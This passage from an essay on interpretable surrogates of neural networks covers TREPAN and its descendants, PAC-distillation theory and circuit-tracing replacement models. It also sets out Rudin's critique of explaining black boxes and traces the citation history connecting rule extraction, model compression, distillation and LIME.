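In a small example with 13 concepts, "loan applicant" covers two, so its information content (IC) is 0.73. The program multiplies each test's information gain by 1 − IC, so a test of this feature with a gain of 0.28 counts as only 0.08. Features missing from the ontology get a gain of zero, so they can never appear in the tree.

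The researchers trained one network on loan decisions and another on heart disease, and extracted six trees from each. They recruited 63 volunteers, including students, friends and acquaintances, and showed each of them trees from one of the two subjects. The table compares the average results:

| Task | Correct, TREPAN | Correct, Trepan Reloaded | Seconds, TREPAN | Seconds, Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
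| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 | 24 |
| Judge a statement about the tree | 78% | 90% | 28 | 21 |
| Find a change that would alter the decision | 49% | 67% | 117 | 58 |

People made more mistakes and took longer with more complex trees, which gives some support to Craven's use of size as a stand-in for comprehensibility. But Trepan Reloaded's trees were easier to use even after controlling for complexity, so the choice of features also matters.

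Fidelity fell only slightly, from 92.75% to 92.64% on the loan data and from 89.25% to 88.17% on heart disease. However, the loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education. TREPAN's small loan tree used both, while Trepan Reloaded's left them out and tested gender first. An applicant could understand the second tree perfectly and conclude that credit history has no effect on the network's decision.

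Confalonieri and colleagues scored answers against the tree, so they would have marked that conclusion correct. Their study measured whether people understood the copy, while the diabetes study also checked whether the copy's answers held for the original model.

### How much work a faithful copy takes

Craven had found no theory that could tell him how much work a given fidelity would take. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, set out to supply one by defining "PAC-distillation", after probably approximately correct learning. The copier receives the original model f and n inputs drawn at random from an unknown distribution. It must return a copy g from a chosen class, such as small decision trees, so that

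Pr[ g(x) ≠ f(x) ] ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. An ε of 0.05 means a fidelity of at least 95%. Unlike in ordinary learning, the copier has the whole model, including its weights, and can run it on any input.

The number of inputs can be very small if the chosen class always contains a copy as close as anyone could want. In that case

n = ln(1/δ) / ε

inputs are enough, however complicated the models are. With ε and δ both at 0.05, that is 60. But a tree small enough to read usually can't match a network this closely. The goal is then to find the best tree available, and Boix-Adserà proved that some classes of model make this expensive. With 20 yes-or-no features, getting within one percentage point of the best copy can take at least 262,144 inputs in the worst case.

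If a network uses only k of its d yes-or-no features, the copier can find those k quickly by querying the network. It starts with two inputs that get different answers and repeatedly halves the number of features on which they differ, keeping the answers different, until only one feature is left. With 100 features, this takes about seven queries for each relevant feature. Trying all 2ᵏ settings of the relevant features then gives a complete description of the network's answers.

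Copying a network into a small decision tree is much harder. The problem is NP-hard using only queries to the network, even when some small tree matches the network exactly, so no known method solves every case efficiently. TREPAN runs quickly because it searches greedily, without a guarantee of finding the best tree.

Boix-Adserà avoids this problem by looking inside the network. The method assumes that a network that has learned a tree also represents the tree's steps internally, and that weighted sums of its units' outputs can reveal them. It first tests single conditions, such as "feature 3 is on", keeps those it can find in the network, and extends them one condition at a time. It then assembles the best tree from the remaining combinations. The computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem if all inputs are equally likely, but may grow exponentially with the tree's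 depth for other distributions.

In a test, networks learned random trees with 100 features. For trees five levels deep, the most thorough setting recovered four of the five trees exactly and matched the fifth on 97% of inputs, after checking about 0.02% of the possible combinations.

The theory partly answers the question Craven left open. It identifies when copying a model takes few resources and when it doesn't, and it shows that access to the weights can help, although such access gave Craven's MofN-sws no advantage. A hospital can't use the theory to predict how large a tree it needs to copy its network with 95% fidelity, because nobody knows in advance whether that network resembles a small tree.

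### Replacing parts of a language model

Researchers have built more readable copies of some parts of modern language models, though a decision tree could not stand in for such a model. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic made a "replacement model" for an 18-layer language model. Unlike TREPAN's black-box copying, this method uses the original's internal values, but it raises the same question of how faithful the copy is to the original.

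Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token. MLPs are hard to read because many units are active at once. A transcoder is a wider substitute for an MLP in which only a few units, called features, are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced a way to trace computations through transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, which takes the MLP input at each layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

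Replacing every MLP produces a complete copy, though it still uses the original's attention. According to Knowledge Atlas' summary of *Circuit Tracing*, the largest version's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. This is not directly comparable with TREPAN's roughly 90%, because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. But on the other half of the prompts, explaining how the copy reached its answer would mean explaining a different answer from the original's.

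The researchers therefore also built a "local" replacement model for each prompt they studied. As Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains, it adds back the reconstruction error:

corrected output = transcoder's output + (MLP's output − transcoder's output)

If the MLP's output is 2.0 and the transcoder's is 1.7, the correction is 0.3. Adding the correction reproduces the MLP's output exactly on this prompt however bad the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence of fidelity. The correction stays fixed when someone changes a feature. If the MLP would then give 1.9 and the transcoder gives 1.2, the corrected output is 1.5 instead of 1.9. The size of the corrections also matters, because they are the part of the computation that the readable features do not explain.

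*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes two ways of scoring such copies. Reconstruction measures how closely a substitute's output matches that of the layer it replaces. Replacement measures how closely the whole model's predictions match the original's once the substitutes are in place, using the most likely token and the KL divergence. A copy may score well on reconstruction but badly on replacement, because small errors in early layers change the inputs to later ones.

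Neither score is enough to tell whether the copy works the same way as the original. A cross-layer transcoder can send a result straight to a late layer, so it may reproduce the result of a multi-step calculation without doing the intermediate steps. Changing a feature in both models and comparing the effects is a better test.

Researchers from five organisations have worked together to replicate and extend circuit tracing, according to Neuronpedia, a website for such work. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the approach to image generators. It tests full replacement by generating images from 512 prompts with and without the substitutes, starting from the same random numbers both times.

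### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people should not rely on explanations of black boxes in areas such as medicine and criminal justice. The part of the argument that concerns surrogates runs as follows:

1. A surrogate either matches the original on every input or differs from it on some.
2. Where it differs, its explanation is wrong, and anyone who relies on it there will be misled.
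3. If it matches everywhere, it can do the original's job, so nobody needs the original.
4. A readable model can usually be about as accurate as a black box on such problems.
5. Developers should therefore train a readable model in the first place.

The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, because without it a hospital might have to choose between a readable model and an accurate one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and criticizes most developers for never trying to build a readable alternative.

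One reply to the second premise is that an approximation with a known error can still be informative. A hospital could run both models on every patient and withhold the surrogate's explanation whenever they disagreed. A surrogate can also suggest faults to check for in the original model, as in the diabetes study. The researchers confirmed the finding about nail infections in the forest, so it did not depend on the tree being right everywhere.

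This reply works well for audits but less well for explaining a decision to the person it affects. The known error is an average over the cases someone tested, and it may be much higher for unusual patients. Two models can also give the same answer for different reasons. If two medical tests nearly always agree, a tree may use one while the network uses the other, and the patient would get the right diagnosis but the wrong explanation for it. Comparing answers would not reveal this, so the second premise understates the problem.

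The third premise is correct about running a model but leaves out how people obtain one. Frosst and Hinton's trees were more accurate with a teacher than without one. Confalonieri and colleagues found that TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on both of their data sets, and much simpler. The network may therefore be needed to find the readable model, even if nobody uses the network afterwards. This is consistent with Rudin's recommendation, since the hospital still ends up with a readable model. The comparison with C4.5 also doesn't rule out that a better learning algorithm could find an equally good tree directly from the data.

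Boix-Adserà instead concludes from the same premise that if one class of models can always be converted efficiently into another, the first should count as at least as interpretable as the second, because anyone could convert a model and read the result. On this view, a network that computes a small tree is no more of a black box than the tree, provided someone has a practical method for extracting the tree.

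The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. In Confalonieri and colleagues' heart-disease data, the network was right on 94.65% of cases and TREPAN's trees on 86.02%, so a hospital that switched to such a tree would misdiagnose about nine more patients in every hundred. In Craven's experiments, the difference on heart disease was only 1.3 percentage points. Even a large gap for one kind of tree doesn't show that every readable model would fall short. But nobody has a readable model that can do the job of a language model, so developers of language models can't follow Rudin's advice even if they accept the criticism of surrogates.

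For a problem like heart disease, a developer can test the fourth premise by training the best readable model available and comparing its accuracy with the black box's. If the two models are about equally accurate, there is little reason to use the black box and explain it with a surrogate. If the black box is much more accurate, a surrogate can help find its faults, but a doctor should not give a patient the surrogate's reasons without checking them against the black box.

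## Who cited whom: the evidence for a line of descent

TREPAN, model compression, distillation and LIME all fit one model to another's answers, but the idea is simple enough that several groups could have had it independently. Reference lists help to show who built on whom, because a citation shows that the authors knew of an earlier work. The evidence of descent is stronger if they also borrowed a method, as Craven and Shavlik took m-of-n tests from ID2-of-3. Authors can also work differently because of an earlier result, but a citation alone doesn't show that they did. A researcher could cite TREPAN for its trees without learning which queries made them faithful.

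The table shows what the reference lists of four later works contain:

| Work | References | TREPAN conference paper | Craven's thesis | Work on copying models to save computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) | 19 | Yes | No | Zeng and Martinez |
| Hinton and colleagues (2015) | 9 | No | No | The 2006 paper; Li, Zhao, Huang and Gong |
| Main LIME paper (2016) | 29 | Yes | No | None |
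| Molnar and colleagues (2020) | 132 | Yes | No | None |

### From readable trees to compression

The compression researchers also cite Domingos's 1997 paper on CMM, so they knew about readable copies as well as fast ones. They don't cite Breiman and Shang's born again trees, or Menke and Martinez, who had trained small networks on a large network's answers three years earlier.

Zeng and Martinez's paper is the closest in method among the earlier works on the list, because they too had copied an ensemble into a single network to save computation. TREPAN is less similar because its copy was a tree for people to read. One of the three samplers that the compression group compared probably came from a 2005 paper on the list by Lowd and Domingos, about estimating probabilities with naive Bayes models. Domingos wrote or co-wrote three of the 19 references.

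At Brigham Young University, the work passed more directly from one researcher to another. Martinez had worked with Zeng on copying ensembles before chairing the committee for Menke's thesis on simplifying networks, and then wrote about the thesis's method with Menke.

Like Craven, the compression group found that realistic inputs make better copies. They could conclude this from their own comparison of samplers, without Craven's experiments. The TREPAN paper they cited does not describe the most striking of those experiments.

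### An experiment few readers would find

Craven's clearest evidence about queries is in his thesis, where TREPAN's trees for the telephone-fault task were more faithful when it didn't use the inputs it generated. Craven and Shavlik's conference paper covers four other tasks, and its abstract emphasises that the trees are comprehensible and have high fidelity. Three of the four lists in the table include the conference paper, and none includes the thesis. Someone who followed the citation would have learned that TREPAN worked well, but not how badly its generator could fail.

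In their survey, Molnar and colleagues warn that altering dependent features separately can produce misleading interpretations, which is close to Craven's explanation of the telephone results. They seem to have got this warning from statisticians who were measuring feature importance in random forests, with no connection to rule extraction. They cite eight works when discussing the problem, the earliest a 2008 paper by Strobl and colleagues on random forests. They cite TREPAN only once, in a list of surrogate methods elsewhere in the survey.

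### What Hinton's group took from Caruana's

Hinton and colleagues wrote that Caruana and his collaborators had already pioneered a version of their strategy and had shown convincingly that it worked. In their lecture slides, *Dark knowledge*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean said that the 2006 group "had the same idea" but transferred the knowledge differently. They also showed that matching logits, the earlier group's method, is a special case of distillation.

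It is less clear whether they got the idea from the 2006 paper or recognised it there afterwards. Vinyals described the idea's origins in Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*. Running an ensemble was cumbersome and took a lot of computation, and the researchers wanted to put its abilities into a single model. They had also noticed that ordinary training penalised a network as much for confusing a dog with a fox as for confusing it with a pizza. They suspected that the ensemble's outputs contained information about which mistakes were less bad, and they used soft targets to pass this on to the single model.

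Zeng and Martinez found in 2000 that training a copy on an ensemble's probabilities worked better than training it on the winning class. The 2006 paper cited them, but Hinton and colleagues did not, so Hinton's group probably discovered the advantage of probabilities independently. In 2014, Li, Zhao, Huang and Gong also trained a small speech network on a larger one's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues said they had only recently learned of this work. Li and colleagues left the temperature at 1 and used a large set of unlabelled recordings. Their best student closed 28% of the gap between the small and large networks' error rates, compared with about 91% for the student in Hinton and colleagues' handwritten-digit experiment, which was a different and much easier task.

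Hinton and colleagues suggested that so few people had pursued the idea because researchers tended to think of a network's knowledge as its weights, which made it hard to see how a model of a different form could contain the same knowledge. This is easier to see if knowledge is defined as the mapping from inputs to outputs. Researchers who used pedagogical extraction had defined it this way since the early 1990s, and TREPAN copied a network's behaviour into a tree, which has no weights.

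None of the nine references in Hinton and colleagues' distillation paper is about rule extraction, but this doesn't prove that they had never heard of it. They also don't cite Ba and Caruana's 2013 paper on training student networks on logits, even though they discuss that technique at length. They may have known about rule extraction and thought it irrelevant to making networks faster.

### The two sources of LIME

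Ribeiro and colleagues, who designed LIME, described its ancestry more openly. Their companion paper divided earlier black-box methods into two groups. The first group fitted a readable model to the black box's predictions, and the paper gave TREPAN and a 2010 method by Baehrens and colleagues as examples. The second group altered the inputs and observed how the black box's output changed, as Strumbelj and Kononenko had done, also in 2010. They said that LIME did both.

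Baehrens and colleagues explained single predictions six years before LIME. Their method, the Parzen method in the LIME experiments, judges each feature by the gradient, or how quickly the predicted probability changes with that feature. This works poorly when the model is confident. If a patient's predicted risk is 99.9%, a slightly higher or lower blood pressure may hardly change it, so the gradient is close to zero even if blood pressure was a major reason for the prediction. LIME avoids this by making larger changes, such as removing half the words in a review.

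In 2010, Strumbelj and Kononenko used game theory to measure how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. Lundberg and Lee later used game theory in KernelSHAP, so the 2010 paper is at least as natural an ancestor of that method as TREPAN.

Singh, one of LIME's designers, had co-written a 2015 paper with Sanchez and others that Ribeiro and colleagues grouped with TREPAN as an attempt to approximate a whole model with a readable one. In the main LIME paper, they argued that such methods have difficulty staying faithful near a single case, and said that their experiments demonstrated this. The global method they tested was by Baehrens and colleagues. Ribeiro and colleagues had taken TREPAN's basic procedure and rejected its global scope without testing TREPAN itself.

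LIME's designers also accepted that a more faithful explanation may have to be longer, which was one of the main findings of Craven's experiments. For this they cited a 2014 position paper by Freitas, who favoured controlling the trade-off between fidelity and interpretability. To show how much readers differ, they also used Freitas's example of one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently analysed 29,050.

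The main LIME paper cites no work on compression or distillation. It cites Caruana, who co-wrote "Model Compression" (2006), but only for a readable model that predicts pneumonia risk. LIME and distillation appeared only a year apart. Both can be traced back to TREPAN, LIME directly and distillation through "Model Compression". On this evidence, LIME developed separately from distillation.

### Earlier teachers and students

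Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks that process sequences, has a claim to have distilled one network into another before Craven and Shavlik copied any. In a technical report dated April 30, 1991, he described a hierarchy of recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and keep a memory of what came before. It worked roughly as follows:

1. A lower network, the automatizer, tries to predict the next item in the sequence.
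2. It passes only the items it failed to predict to a higher network, the chunker, which therefore has a much shorter sequence to learn.
3. The automatizer also learns to predict the chunker's internal states.
4. Once it can do this well, it can make the chunker's predictions itself, and the chunker is no longer needed.

In *Five Months in Munich*, the newsletter writer akmaier describes Schmidhuber's 1991 method as distilling a teacher into a student that does not forget its old skills. The description is fair, and the method predates the forerunner of TREPAN by three years. But the automatizer learns from the chunker's internal states, so the chunker isn't a black box. The sequence also supplies the inputs, so nobody has to choose a query distribution. None of the four reference lists includes the 1991 report, so Schmidhuber may have been first without influencing the others.

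In 1992, several groups of physicists used statistical mechanics to analyse how a student network learns from examples labelled by a teacher network. They wanted a theory of learning, and the teacher stood for the rule to be learned. Its answers were correct by definition, so the student's fidelity to it was the same as accuracy, and the conflict Zhou described could not arise. The shared words "teacher" and "student" don't prove a connection with distillation. Hinton and colleagues didn't use them in their paper, and called their two networks the "cumbersome" model and the "distilled" model.

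*Distilling Model Knowledge*, a 2015 thesis, adds another possible ancestor, a 2005 paper by Snelson and Ghahramani. The thesis brings together five names for related ideas, including distillation, model compression and "compact approximations", a term from that paper, but not rule extraction. It applies distillation to classifiers, and also to Bayesian inference and generative models, which Craven's work did not cover.

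Sensitivity analysis is another possible ancestor of LIME. This field studies how uncertainty in a mathematical model's output depends on its inputs. Molnar and colleagues point out that its methods overlap with Shapley values, but that it treats the distribution of the inputs differently from research on explaining machine learning models. They recommend that researchers who explain such models learn more from sensitivity analysis.

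### Who kept rule extraction in use

Research on rule extraction continued while compression and distillation developed. In the 2000s, Baesens, Martens, Huysmans and their colleagues worked on readable models for credit scoring, where a bank may have to explain why it refused a loan. In 2011, long before most studies of this kind, Huysmans, Baesens and three others published a test of how well people understood decision tables, trees and rules. Molnar and colleagues cite it to support treating trees and rules as interpretable.

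Martens provides a second link between this community and LIME. A 2014 paper by Martens and Provost explained how a model had classified a document. Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with a similar procedure, the greedy method in their experiments, so they knew some of the newer data-mining work on explanation.

Other researchers continued to develop TREPAN itself. *X-TREPAN* (2015), published in the same year as Hinton and colleagues' paper, keeps TREPAN's best-first growth and its rule for using queries to enlarge small samples. Confalonieri and colleagues' Trepan Reloaded came later. Both programs clearly descend from TREPAN, because they reuse specific parts of it as well as its name.

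### Where the histories begin

Most accounts of distillation start much later than 1996. Quanta Magazine dates the idea to the 2015 paper, which was rejected by a conference but had more than 25,000 citations by the time of the article. *Rectified Decision Trees* (2020) also calls that paper the first work on distillation, and describes the use of distillation for interpretability as recent. It gives Frosst and Hinton's soft decision tree as an example, but says their training method can't be applied directly to ordinary decision trees. Craven and Shavlik had fitted trees with definite branches to a network's answers two decades earlier.

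*Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) comes closer to joining the two subjects. It describes both rule extraction and distillation as ways to extract knowledge from a network, but it says that people first used model compression to reduce computation and only later to make models interpretable. For copying in general, explanation came first, since TREPAN appeared ten years before the 2006 compression paper.

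Histories of interpretability leave a similar gap. Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describes how the researchers who popularised backpropagation in 1986 examined the weights of a small trained network and found that it had learned a sensible way to recognise symmetry. His account of explaining networks after training then skips to 2012, when the AlexNet network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Molnar and colleagues go back to the regression models of the early 19th century in their historical section, but they also omit the extraction of rules from networks in the 1990s. They mention the link between surrogates and distillation only in a footnote.

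A change in vocabulary may be part of the reason. Molnar and colleagues dated the field's takeoff to around 2015 by counting searches and papers that used the terms "Interpretable Machine Learning" and "Explainable AI". Craven and his contemporaries called their work rule extraction, so a count of the newer terms would miss most of it.

*A Brief History of Model Distillation* (TheSequence, 2026) says the usual story leaves out almost a decade, and begins in 2006 instead. The reference list of the 2006 paper leads back another ten years, to TREPAN.
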